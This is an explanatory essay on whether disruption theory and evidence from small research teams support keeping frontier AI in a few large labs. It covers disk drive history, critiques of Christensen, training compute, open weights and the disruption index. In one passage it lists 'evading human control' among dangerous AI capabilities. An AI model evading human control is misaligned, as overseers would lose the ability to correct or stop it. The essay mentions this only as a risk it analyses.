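# Small Teams, Disruptive Innovation and the Case for Concentrating Frontier AI in Large Labs

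## What the argument says and what its terms mean

In management research, a disruptive innovation is a product that at first looks worse to most customers of the established firms, sells first to a neglected or new market, and improves there until it takes the mainstream market too. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School introduced the theory in 1995, drawing largely on a study of disk drive makers. Earlier writers had attributed the decline of leading firms to complex technology, poor judgement or inertia. Christensen thought many of these firms failed while doing what good managers do. They served their best customers, who had no use yet for the new product.

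Carried over to artificial intelligence, the theory suggests a risk to public safety as well as to market leaders. An outsider might be the first to build an AI system that can do great harm, and somebody who fears this may want to keep the most capable systems inside a few large companies. The full argument has five premises:

1. Disruptive innovations tend to come from small outsiders, because incumbents (firms already established in a market) starve such projects of money and staff.
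2. A dangerous AI capability could arrive through an innovation of this kind.
3. Many independent groups could therefore reach one. An independent group is an organisation that can build or run a capable system without another developer's permission.
4. Each further group adds risk.
5. Keeping frontier capability, meaning whatever the most capable models of the day can do, in a few large labs would cut the number of groups and make the remaining ones easier to oversee.

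The argument's premises come from different people, some of whom accept one premise and reject another. The claim about small outsiders comes from business history. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) explains it by resource allocation, the process by which a firm decides which projects get money and staff. Interviews with managers at established disk drive companies showed that this process favoured improvements with high margins and large, familiar markets. It left projects for small markets whose customers nobody could yet describe short of money and staff, and even senior managers found it hard to redirect the money. Because the explanation is about customers and profits, it gives no reason to think that small outsiders are cleverer, or that large firms overlook inventions their customers would gladly pay for.

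### Training compute, open weights and dangerous capabilities

The other premises depend on how developers build AI systems. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running computers through huge amounts of text or other data and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the computing alone cost at least $4.6 million. The computer scientist Konwinski (2026),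 in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. Here, a large lab is a developer that can pay such sums and has the staff to use the machines.

But any fixed level of performance gets cheaper with time. Pilz and colleagues model this in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of compute *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ is the price performance of the hardware. That compute yields performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ is the efficiency of the training methods. Performance for a given investment is therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), and both functions rise from year to year. So more groups can afford a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training a model to sort the pictures of ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in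 2021. But the same progress also gives the biggest spenders more for their money (the performance effect), so they can stay ahead while others reach the performance they used to have.

A group can skip the expense of training if a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer cannot take the weights back, and it loses the ability to monitor users and cut them off that it would have if it offered the model only over the internet. Asawa and Gonzalez (2026) want more open science in AI, but they concede in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that nobody has a way to enforce safeguards on such a model after a broad release. "Reaching" a capability can thus mean inventing a method, paying for a training run or downloading a file, and downloading a file requires no innovation by the group that does it.

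A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause mass harm if people misuse it or lose control of the system. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of exploiting weaknesses in computer security, designing biological weapons and evading human control. They distinguish capabilities from performance, such as a model's error when it predicts text. Performance improves continuously, whereas a capability may emerge abruptly, so a developer who knows the size of a training run may still not know what the finished model will be able to do. A capability does not become harmless just because it is no longer new. An ability that one lab has this year may be in a free download some years later, and a better model elsewhere helps only if someone can use it for defence.

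### From a new method to fewer labs

In *Foom and Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that a dangerous system could come from almost anywhere. He understands superintelligence as figuring things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain, and he does not expect large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, ever to reach it. He expects a different learning algorithm to do so, one closer to that of the human cortex, and he takes the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. He guesses that training a system of this kind to human level would take something like one gaming graphics card, and a thousand times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of actors around the world would then be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

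Byrnes offers the hardware figure as a guess and does not defend it in the essay. He also estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. But the claim that many groups could reach a dangerous capability does not depend on Byrnes being right. Falling training costs and open weights would also bring such a capability within reach of more groups, though only after a large lab had reached it.

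The simplest argument that each additional group adds risk is arithmetical. If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *q* of 5%, that chance is about 40% for ten groups. Real groups copy one another's methods and mistakes, so their risks are hardly independent, and some groups may reduce the danger by finding flaws in other people's systems. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* instead bases its case for mergers between competitors on racing. Several leading companies may each become less cautious to get ahead, and merely believing they are in a race could speed them up. This second mechanism applies only to groups near the front, so a hobbyist with a downloaded model adds to the number of people who could cause an accident without giving leading labs a reason to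 hurry.

The final step, to a policy, contains two claims that people often confuse. The first is that fewer groups should have frontier capability. Asawa and Gonzalez describe a camp that holds this view and wants to tightly control access to frontier models and prevent the ability to create them from spreading. The second is that large labs are easier to supervise. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that a law on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, and a person can agree with that without wanting to exclude other developers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the regulation plans of three AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a person can support those plans on the same terms. All three aimed at a small class of very powerful models, and none called for a broad crackdown.

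Critics doubt that the two claims can be kept separate in practice. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Allyn reported the objection that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. A month earlier, Amodei had described the opposite intention, saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought considered the extreme case, a single Western project to build human-level AI, and tentatively judged it more harmful than helpful because it would concentrate so much power.

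### Four meanings of "small"

The word "small" can refer to at least four kinds of group, and evidence about one of them may be worthless for another.

- **A small team inside a large firm.** Eight researchers working at Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. They had a giant company's computers at their disposal.
- **A small firm.** Two years after GPT-3, the startup Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, as Pilz and colleagues note.
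- **An outsider to the industry.** The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which already owned thousands of AI chips.
- **A group with little computing power.** The researchers who worry Byrnes experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. None of them has yet produced the system he fears, so this example is a conjecture.

Christensen's theory is about a smaller company with fewer resources than the incumbent. A small team inside a large firm can instead help the incumbent defend itself. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, review cases in which incumbents kept their position by setting up a separate unit with the freedom to pursue the new product. If small teams do the most original research, that supports large labs with many small teams at least as much as it supports startups.

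Much of the public argument confuses new companies with small ones. The venture capital firm a16z wrote in its recommendations for the US government's AI action plan that startups, not "Big Tech incumbents", had made all the recent cutting-edge AI products. That can be true only if OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups. Konwinski groups the same two companies with Google and likens all three to the telecom and computing incumbents of the early internet. Both descriptions are defensible, since OpenAI and Anthropic were recent entrants and are now large labs. But their success shows only that a newcomer with enormous funding can reach the frontier. It is not evidence that a dangerous system can be trained with little computing power, which would have to be true for tens of thousands of groups to be able to train one.

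### Three meanings of "disruptive"

In Christensen's sense, a disruptive innovation must start either at the low end of a market, among customers who would accept something plainer and cheaper, or in a new market, among people who previously bought nothing of the kind. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald therefore deny that Uber disrupted the taxi business. Uber began in San Francisco, which had plenty of taxis, and offered people who already took them a better service. That makes it mostly a sustaining innovation, an improvement that existing customers want. Sustaining innovations can be as small as a fifth razor blade or as large as a major breakthrough, so the size of a technical advance does not determine whether it is disruptive.

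Researchers who study science use the word differently. Their disruption index, *D*, measures whether later work cites a paper in place of the work it built on, and has nothing to do with markets. In everyday speech, "disruptive" just describes a breakthrough or anything that shakes up an industry. This loose use has become far more common than the technical one. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues found 133 academic management articles from 1993 to 2016 that used the vocabulary of disruption, against 66,773 in general-interest outlets.

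The difference matters most when the argument moves from business history to dangerous AI. A disruptive product in Christensen's sense starts out inferior, while Pilz and colleagues expect that dangerous capabilities will probably require high performance. A cheap AI system for neglected customers would ordinarily start behind the frontier, and by the time it caught up, the large labs would have had its abilities for a while. A method that made models much more capable at once would instead be a sustaining innovation for large labs, because their customers already pay for more capable models. Incumbents tend to lead in sustaining innovations. The transformer was such a case, since its inventors first tested it on machine translation, a service that Google had offered for years.

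The scenario in *Foom and Doom 1* partly fits Christensen's pattern. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to start out in demonstrations and niche uses, short of money and attention because language models do most things better. This is much like starting in a neglected market. But Christensen's entrants climb through the market slowly, while Byrnes allows zero to two years between the time when the method seems irrelevant and the arrival of superintelligence. In the cases that Christensen, Raynor and McDonald cite, the computer maker Compaq needed 12 years to catch up with the industry leader DEC, and the steelmaker Nucor needed more than 40 to match its largest rival's revenue. An incumbent has time to notice a competitor that grows this slowly, even if it often fails to act.

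### The dilemma

If outsiders are the source of the danger because a new method will let them do without large data centres, then a policy that gathers capability into large labs may miss the people it is meant to stop. Byrnes himself accepts that many groups could reach a dangerous capability, and for that reason he has little faith in the remedy. He thinks it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what code they run, and he considers regulation of small-scale research with toy models too unlikely to be worth discussing.

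If dangerous capabilities take more compute than outsiders can afford, then outsiders are not the source of the danger, and the expense already keeps most groups out. Konwinski writes that the most capable models, the largest computing clusters and many of the best researchers are gathering in a few closed labs, and that universities can hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems. He fears this concentration. Others may see it as a safeguard, but it exists without the policy, which would only add a second barrier to the one that cost already creates.

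There may be a third case. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to encounter dangerous capabilities first and other groups to acquire them later, so that oversight of a few large developers would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Concentration could then do some good by lengthening the delay before other groups catch up, for instance by keeping model weights from spreading. How much good it does depends on how long the delay would be otherwise, and on whether anyone finds a method that doesn't need large amounts of compute.

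## Christensen's finding about incumbents and how well it has held up

Christensen based his claim about incumbents and outsiders on the history of disk drives, where the evidence for it is good. Researchers who looked for the same pattern in other industries rarely found all of it, and some who accept the pattern explain it differently. Christensen also found that incumbents led every technical change their existing customers wanted, including the most difficult and expensive ones. This second finding has held up at least as well as the first, but people who cite him on small outsiders often omit it.

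### The disk drive study

A disk drive stores data as magnetic marks on a spinning disk, and a tiny electromagnet called the head writes and reads them. A team at IBM built the first one in the 1950s. It was the size of a large refrigerator and held 5 megabytes (MB), about enough for one photograph from a modern phone.

A friend advised Christensen to study the disk drive industry because its companies came and went so fast, much as geneticists study fruit flies. Seventeen firms made disk drives in 1976, all relatively large and diversified. By 1995, all but IBM's operation had failed or been acquired. Another 129 firms entered in the meantime and 109 of them failed, so only about one entrant in six survived even in the industry that Christensen's theory came from.

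In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) used the specifications of every disk drive introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994 to work out which firms were first with each new technology, which firms followed, and how much the technology improved the drives. He counted a firm as established if it already sold drives based on the previous technology, and as an entrant if it was new to the industry. A firm could therefore be an entrant at one change in technology and established at the next, as Seagate was.

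Christensen found that leading firms lost their position over some easy technical changes, even though they had kept up with some very hard ones. This refuted his initial suspicion that they failed because they could not keep up with the pace of technical change. He called that idea the technology mudslide hypothesis, since anyone who stops climbing a mudslide gets buried.

### Changes that incumbents led

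In the 1970s, some manufacturers sensed that they were nearing the storage limit of oxide-coated disks. A very thin metal film seemed likely to hold more. IBM, Control Data, Digital Equipment, Storage Technology and Ampex pioneered this coating, and experts estimate that each spent more than eight years and $50 million on it. Thin-film heads were even harder to develop, and cost IBM and its rivals more than $100 million each. About sixty firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986. Only four tried thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

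Incumbents' greater financial resources explain part of this, but they also led when a change was cheap. Drives record small markers to show where a new piece of data begins, and more efficient codes for these markers left more of the disk free for data. Established firms were the first to use these codes, even though the codes were fairly simple. Christensen found no exception to this pattern among the industry's sustaining innovations, whether radical or incremental, in hardware or software.

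Christensen's result doesn't follow from his definition of a sustaining technology. He called a technology sustaining if it continued the existing improvement in capacity and recording density, and only then looked at who had introduced it. A start-up could have led the way with a sustaining technology, but he found no case in which one had.

### Changes that incumbents missed

Newcomers did win when the disks became smaller. The small drives mostly used standard parts in a simpler arrangement, so they required little new science. But they held less than the existing drives, and at first only makers of a new kind of computer had a use for them.

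| New disk size | First important buyers | Who led | What established makers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch (1978–80) | Minicomputer makers | Entrants, including Shugart Associates and Quantum | Two-thirds never made one; the others were about two years late |
| 5.25-inch (1980) | Makers of desktop computers | Seagate and other entrants | Half had one by 1985 |
| 3.5-inch (1984) | Makers of portable computers | Rodime, then Conner Peripherals | 35% had one by 1988 |
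| 2.5-inch (1989) | Makers of notebook computers | Prairietek, then Conner within a year | The other leading makers all followed by late 1991 |
| 1.8-inch (1992) | Makers of portable heart monitors | Entrants | Had 2% of sales in 1995 |

The change from 8-inch to 5.25-inch drives shows how this worked. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive cost $3,000 and held 60 MB. It was the standard drive for minicomputers, which were small enough to stand beside a desk. A typical 5.25-inch drive cost $2,000 but held only 10 MB, which made each megabyte four times as expensive. It also took 160 milliseconds to find data, compared with 30 for the larger drive. Minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60 MB, so they had no reason to buy the smaller drive.

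But the smaller drive weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and took up about a quarter of the space, so it fitted into a desktop computer. Seagate had introduced the size in 1980, when nobody knew whether many people would want a hard drive on their desk. Seagate and the other entrants found their market by trial and error, selling to anyone who would buy.

Then the drives improved faster than their users' needs grew. The capacity of new 5.25-inch drives rose by about 50% a year during the 1980s, while the disk capacity of a typical minicomputer rose by about 25%. Suppose that customers want *g* times the capacity of the new drive, that supply grows at a yearly rate *s* and that demand grows at *d*. The new drive catches up after

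*t* = ln *g* / ln[(1 + *s*)/(1 + *d*)] years.

At these rates, a 10 MB drive would take about seven and a half years to catch up with the needs of customers who want 40 MB. Customers who need less capacity could switch earlier. Of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, only Micropolis became a significant maker of 5.25-inch drives. All four had been entrants one generation earlier.

Established firms had the skill to build smaller drives. When the makers of 14-inch drives finally brought out 8-inch models, these performed almost exactly as well as the newcomers' drives. In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), Christensen also examined whether engineers at established firms got less performance out of the same components, perhaps because they were stuck in an old way of thinking. He found no statistically significant difference. His analysis of the changes in drive size left out manufacturers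 that also built computers, such as IBM, because their computer divisions largely determined when they needed a new size. The evidence of delay therefore applies to specialised drive makers and supports few conclusions about the largest company in the business.

### How a project loses its money

Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, combined two older ideas to explain the delay. The first is that a company depends on its customers for the money it needs to survive, so their wishes limit what it can do. The second, from Joseph Bower's 1970 research on how large firms choose investments, is that senior managers mostly see proposals that middle managers have already chosen to support, so they decide less than they appear to. Middle managers risk their reputations if they back a product nobody buys, so they prefer products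 that the company's best customers are asking for.

Seagate went through the whole sequence with the 3.5-inch drive. In early 1985 its engineers had working prototypes, less than a year after the Scottish start-up Rodime had introduced the size. The marketing staff showed them to existing customers such as IBM, which made desktop computers. These customers showed little interest, because they wanted 40 to 60 MB for their next machines and the prototype offered 20 MB at a higher cost per megabyte. The programme manager lowered his sales forecast. Executives then compared the forecast with what Seagate could earn by having the same engineers improve the 5.25-inch drive, and cancelled the project.

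Seagate's marketers had read their existing customers correctly, but the demand for 3.5-inch drives came from other customers. Former Seagate and Miniscribe employees founded Conner Peripherals, which began shipping the drives in 1987, mostly for portable computers, and took in $113 million in its first year. Seagate followed in early 1988, by which time the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of the drives.

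Size makes the problem worse, because a large company needs large new sales to grow. A firm with sales of $1 billion that wants to grow by 20% a year has to find $200 million of new business in the first year. That is more than the total sales of 1.8-inch drives in 1995, three years after they appeared, which were $130 million. A start-up with sales of $5 million can grow by 20% with a single $1 million order. Projects aimed at customers who do not exist yet therefore "languish for lack of impetus and resources", as Christensen and Bower put it.

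Christensen used the term value network for the customers, suppliers and costs that surround a firm and determine what it finds worth making. The 3.5-inch drive had little value in Seagate's network but a great deal in Conner's. This does not explain why newcomers expand beyond their small market. For that, Christensen and colleagues draw on the strategy scholar Ron Adner, who modelled competition between firms that serve different groups of customers. As a cheap product improves, it becomes good enough for the next group of customers upmarket, which gives its maker a reason to expand. The incumbent can usually earn more by moving further upmarket than by fighting to keep its least profitable customers.

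Clark Gilbert's study of how newspapers responded to digital media complicates this explanation. Some newspapers gave the new business plenty of money when their executives saw it as a threat; seeing it as an opportunity did not have the same effect. Many of the well-funded projects still failed to adapt because other habits of the organisation held them back. Underfunding is therefore one way for an incumbent to fail at a disruptive innovation, but money alone may not prevent failure.

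### The 2.5-inch drive

Newcomers did not win every time disk drives got smaller: an incumbent, Conner, took the market for 2.5-inch drives from the start-up that introduced them. Prairietek, of Longmont, Colorado, released the first 2.5-inch drive in 1989 and captured nearly all of a $30 million market. Conner announced its own version in early 1990 and had 95% of the market by the end of that year. Prairietek declared bankruptcy in late 1991. The new drive held much less data than the 3.5-inch drives Conner was already selling.

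Conner's customers gave it a reason to back the 2.5-inch drive. It sold 3.5-inch drives to Toshiba, Zenith and Sharp, which made laptops and were becoming the leading makers of notebook computers. They cared about weight, ruggedness and power consumption, and the 2.5-inch drive was better on all three. For Conner it was a sustaining innovation, even though it looked just like the disruptive drives before it, so the company could back it without taking engineers away from what its best customers wanted.

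It would be a little unfair to suspect Christensen of calling the drive sustaining only because an incumbent won, since anybody could have asked a laptop maker in 1989 what it needed. But the example makes the theory harder to use. Besides the technical description of a product, an observer has to know who the customers are, which company already serves them and what they will pay for.

The same technology can be sustaining for some businesses and disruptive for others. According to Christensen and colleagues, the internet was a sustaining innovation for catalogue retailers, who could use it to do their existing work at lower cost, but a disruptive one for shops. In the 1950s the American electronics company RCA tried to put transistors into products that already used vacuum tubes, while Sony put them into small radios for teenagers who had no radio of their own.

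### New firms were not always small

Christensen compared new firms with established ones, not small teams with large ones, and the new firms were not always small or short of backers. Shugart Associates, one of the four pioneers of the 8-inch drive, had belonged to Xerox since 1977. Conner started with a $30 million investment from Compaq, which then bought nearly all of Conner's first-year output. Such entrants all lacked existing customers who wanted something else.

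This is why Christensen advised incumbents to set up separate units, which can welcome small orders and look for their own customers. In Gilbert's study, one newspaper kept its lead in the move to digital media, and it had set up a separate venture from the start.

Something similar happened at Quantum, more or less by accident. Quantum was one of the most successful makers of 8-inch drives but missed the 5.25-inch generation almost completely. It also owned part of a small company, Plus Development, which designed a 3.5-inch product. When Quantum's revenue collapsed in 1986 and 1987, it reabsorbed Plus, dropped its older drives and gave Plus's executives the top jobs. Christensen saw this as a new company replacing the old one under the same name. But the innovation that the main organisation had missed still came from the incumbent's own small subsidiary.

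### Christensen's cases under review

Most of the original evidence came from one unusual industry. To see how far the theory extends, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh reexamined 77 examples from two books by Christensen, one written with Michael Raynor. They published the results in MIT Sloan Management Review as *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). For each example, they surveyed and interviewed at least one expert, such as a historian of meatpacking or the head of medical imaging at a large hospital. They promised the experts anonymity and avoided mentioning disruptive innovation until the end of each conversation.

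King and Baatartogtokh extracted four conditions from the theory: incumbents were steadily improving their products, those improvements went beyond what customers could use (Christensen calls this overshooting), the incumbents were able to respond to a newcomer, and they floundered because of the newcomer.

| Condition | Cases that met it | Share of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 | 69% |
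| They overshot what customers could use | 17 | 22% |
| They were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| They floundered as a result | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks were among the seven cases that met every condition. Many of the others missed a condition for ordinary reasons. Local butchers had used the same tools for decades before large slaughterhouses displaced them, so they were hardly improving. A doctor who was asked whether surgeons had overshot their patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived wondered what that would mean: "too little risk of death?" American law schools could not have moved their courses online even if they had wanted to, because the American Bar Association limits online hours.

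The 9% is as low as it is mainly because only 17 of the 77 cases involved overshooting, so no more than 17 could have met all four conditions. The AI argument doesn't depend on overshooting, only on incumbents losing ground to a newcomer even though they could have responded. Incumbents were able to respond in 47 cases and floundered in 48, so between 18 and 47 cases must have met both conditions. That makes the pattern fairly common, but far from the near-certainty Christensen suggested when he wrote that disruptive firms would always take over the older markets.

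Some features of the study favour Christensen. He and Raynor had chosen the examples themselves, and when experts disagreed about whether a condition was met, King and Baatartogtokh counted it as met. But a single expert's opinion decided many cases, and asking whether products improved faster than "most customers could absorb" encourages the answer no. The study also cannot show how often outsiders with inferior products fail, because its examples were all supposed successes.

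In the interviews, King and Baatartogtokh also heard other reasons for incumbents' troubles. American steel companies had promised health care and pensions that they could no longer afford once foreign competition arrived. In at least 40% of the cases, changing conditions made size a greater advantage, as when railways and refrigeration allowed a few big meatpackers to supply the whole country. And at least 30% of the cases involved a gold rush, in which old and new firms all tried out business ideas. Most of the winners were new because there were many more new firms.

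The number of entrants alone doesn't explain their success with small disk drives. The industry had 17 firms in 1976, and 129 more entered it. If numbers had been enough, entrants would also have won most of the contests in sustaining technologies, but they won none. Something about the small drives in particular must have held the established firms back.

### Cannibalisation

Economists have a simpler possible explanation for incumbents' slowness than customers' influence over middle managers. A firm that launches a new product may lose sales of its old one, a loss known as cannibalisation. If the new product would bring in a profit of *v* but reduce an incumbent's profit on its old product by *c*, the incumbent gains only *v* − *c*, so it has less reason to hurry than an entrant, which gains the full *v*.

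But if a rival is about to launch the product anyway, the incumbent will lose its old sales whatever it does, so it may do better to move first and keep the rival out. The new product may also cost an incumbent more or less to develop than it would cost an entrant. Theory does not determine which of these effects is largest.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured incumbents' incentives to innovate using data on disk drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. He built a model in which firms decide when to innovate while taking their rivals' likely decisions into account, and fitted it to what the firms had done. Incumbents held back even though they had a strong motive to pre-empt entrants and substantially lower costs. Cannibalisation can explain at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants, slightly more than the 51% Igami estimated in a draft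 four years earlier.

Igami thus confirms that incumbents were slower but disagrees with Christensen about why. Christensen thought established firms often worried needlessly about cannibalisation. Conner sold its first 3.5-inch drives mainly for portable computers, which Seagate did not supply, so Seagate could have sold some to that market in 1985 without hurting its main business. Seagate instead waited until the drives were good enough for desktop computers, where they did replace its older product. By 1991 it had sold almost no 3.5-inch drives to makers of portables, and it shipped many of them with frames to fit the space for a 5.25-inch drive.

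Both explanations can be partly true, because Igami's figure leaves up to 43% of the gap for other causes. But they have different implications for anyone worried about surprises. A company captive to its customers may not notice where a new product is going, while a company protecting its old profits may know exactly where the product is going, be able to build it more cheaply than anyone else, and decide to wait.

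The director of a research programme on corporate strategy, one of the experts who spoke to King and Baatartogtokh, also doubted that managers were blind. In his research, firms with the right abilities tended to adopt disruptive innovations, while weaker ones made what money they could from a declining business. Several incumbents may have been right not to compete with the disruptors. For example, an airline that wanted to copy the low-cost carriers would have needed different planes, staff and airports.

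### Seagate's recovery and the theory's critics

The historian Jill Lepore, a colleague of Christensen's at Harvard, made the best-known attack on the theory in *The New Yorker* in 2014. She objected that he had chosen cases to suit his theory and had stopped following them too soon. Seagate looked like a victim of disruption in his account, but it was one of the world's largest disk drive makers when his book came out. Christensen answered in an interview that Lepore had ignored his later work, which addressed many of her points.

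Christensen himself had described Seagate's recovery in a 1993 footnote to *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*. Seagate's revenue had begun to stagnate by 1988 as 3.5-inch drives took sales from its older ones. The next year it bought the disk drive business of Control Data, one of the old industry leaders, and combined Control Data's advanced components with its own skill in mass production. Christensen agreed with most observers that the purchase had saved the company. But by 1993 Seagate had fallen to a weak third place behind Conner and Quantum in its original market, personal computers.

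So Lepore was right that disruption need not kill a company, and Christensen was right that Seagate lost its lead because it had put off the smaller drive. For the argument about AI, a company's eventual fate matters less than who has the technology first. On that question, the history of the 3.5-inch drive favors outsiders less than it first appears to. Rodime was ahead of everyone, but Seagate had working prototypes two years before Conner shipped anything. Christensen's evidence is about who brings a product to market. For a dangerous capability, it matters more who knows how to build it, and a firm that cancels a project may already have that knowledge.

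### Forecasts

A theory that can identify failures beforehand is more useful than one that explains them afterwards, and Christensen's own record of prediction is mixed. In 1995 he and Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch drives were neglecting the 1.8-inch drive just as earlier leaders had neglected smaller sizes. When Gary Marks, a vice president at Conner, disagreed in print, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". The 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes came to dominate the industry, and by 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives, as MIT Sloan Management Review noted. Christensen also predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging, and that Apple's iPhone would fail.

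His supporters can point to better results. Christensen and colleagues report that a set of predictions from 2004 came true in four of six industries. They also describe a test by Raynor on 48 new ventures at the chipmaker Intel. Researchers who did not know how the ventures had turned out read the business plans and applied a rule. It predicted success for a sustaining innovation in a market where Intel was already established, or a disruptive one from an independent unit, and failure for all other ventures. The rule did better than chance, and business students also made better predictions after a short course on the theory.

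This is weak evidence that the theory has predictive value. Only about 10% of the ventures survived, so anyone who predicted failure every time would have been right in about 90% of cases. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that survival is a crude substitute for market leadership. King and Baatartogtokh accept the theory as a warning to managers who may be overlooking something but reject it as a forecast of what most companies will do, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

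Sood and Tellis are more critical of the theory. They argue that it lacks precise definitions and an adequate empirical test, and that parts of it are circular. If an innovation counts as disruptive only once it has displaced the leaders, the claim that disruptive innovations displace leaders is true by definition. To avoid this, they classified 36 technologies from seven markets by whether each was initially worse or better than the dominant one. They found that incumbents introduced the initially inferior technologies about as often as entrants did, and that these technologies rarely brought down established firms. The extent to which newcomers dominated the smaller sizes of disk drive may have been exceptional.

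### Radical innovations from large firms

Critics have done little to weaken the other half of Christensen's result, that incumbents are good at difficult technology. In a 2000 study of radical innovations in consumer durables and office products, the marketing researchers Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis tested what they called the incumbent's curse, the belief that large established companies rarely produce radical innovations. They found that small firms and outsiders were the main source of such products before the Second World War, but that large firms and incumbents had introduced most of them since.

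Chandy and Tellis call a product radical if it uses substantially different technology and serves customers much better than what it replaces. Many disruptive innovations would not qualify, because they begin by serving mainstream customers worse. Their findings contradict anyone who cites Christensen to show that breakthroughs come from small firms, but because of this difference in definition, they do not refute his account of the small disk drives.

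Creanza has more direct evidence that size can cause innovation. He linked firm, patent and inventor data to study the wave of mergers that created many of America's giant corporations around 1900. Among firms that were already innovating, consolidation added about 6 patents and 0.6 breakthroughs a year, roughly fourfold and sixfold increases, respectively. Firms without patents also became more likely to start innovating.

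Corporate research laboratories were an important reason. Creanza found that inventors at firms with a laboratory were more productive, and not only because those firms had hired better inventors. The period he studied ended in 1940, and its great discoveries were in chemistry, electronics and telecommunications, so the size of the effect may differ in other times and fields. But his finding fits what Christensen saw at IBM and Control Data, where researchers could spend eight years on a thin film of metal because customers were waiting for higher-capacity disks.

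## Whether small research teams produce more disruptive work

Company histories reveal little about the size of research teams, since a giant firm may give a project to three people and a start-up may put its whole staff on one. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) measured team size directly in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They found that small teams' work more often displaced earlier work, while large teams' work more often built on it. Their study is the main evidence that small groups do the most disruptive research. Later researchers have challenged its measure of disruption, and in late 2026 they still disagreed about whether larger teams produce more or less disruptive work.

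### The disruption index

Wu and colleagues used an index that Funk and Owen-Smith had designed for patents in 2017. It starts from one paper, called the focal paper, and sorts later papers by what they cite:

- *n*ᵢ is the number that cite the focal paper but none of the sources in its reference list.
- *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its sources.
- *n*ₖ is the number that cite at least one of the sources but not the focal paper.

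The disruption index is then

*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ).

*D* runs from −1 to 1. When later papers cite a paper but not its sources, the paper has presumably replaced those sources, and *D* is high. When they cite both, the paper has developed earlier work, and *D* is low. Suppose ten later papers cite only the paper, five cite both the paper and its sources, and five cite only the sources. Then *D* = (10 − 5) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 0.25. That would put the paper in the top 2% of all papers, because most score very close to zero.

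Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations show the difference. In 1987 Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced a model of self-organised criticality. Most later researchers cite their paper without its sources, so it scores 0.86 for disruption. In 1995 Davis and colleagues made sodium atoms form a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter theorists had predicted in the 1920s. Later researchers nearly always cite the earlier work as well, so the paper scores −0.58, even though the work won Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize.

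Wu and colleagues checked the index against expert opinion by asking 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their fields. The papers the scholars called disruptive averaged a *D* of 0.21, and those they called developmental averaged −0.01.

### From one author to ten

Of the papers by a single author, 8.6% were among the 5% most disruptive, compared with 1.4% of papers by ten authors. Both figures would be 5% if team size made no difference. But ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the 5% most cited.

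The decline began with the second author and continued with each additional one. Teams of one to ten people wrote 98% of the papers, so the finding is mostly about differences within that range. The transformer paper had eight authors, which is a fairly large team by this standard.

To test whether small teams are more disruptive only because they attract different people or choose different subjects, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person, controlling for field and year of publication. Disruption still fell as teams grew, and most of the effect came from people moving between smaller and larger teams. Topic and research design explained only a small part of it. The decline appeared in both theoretical and empirical papers, which the researchers separated using the number of figures as a rough guide. It remained when they removed self-citations, and it appeared in about 90%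 of disciplines. Computer science and engineering were the consistent exceptions.

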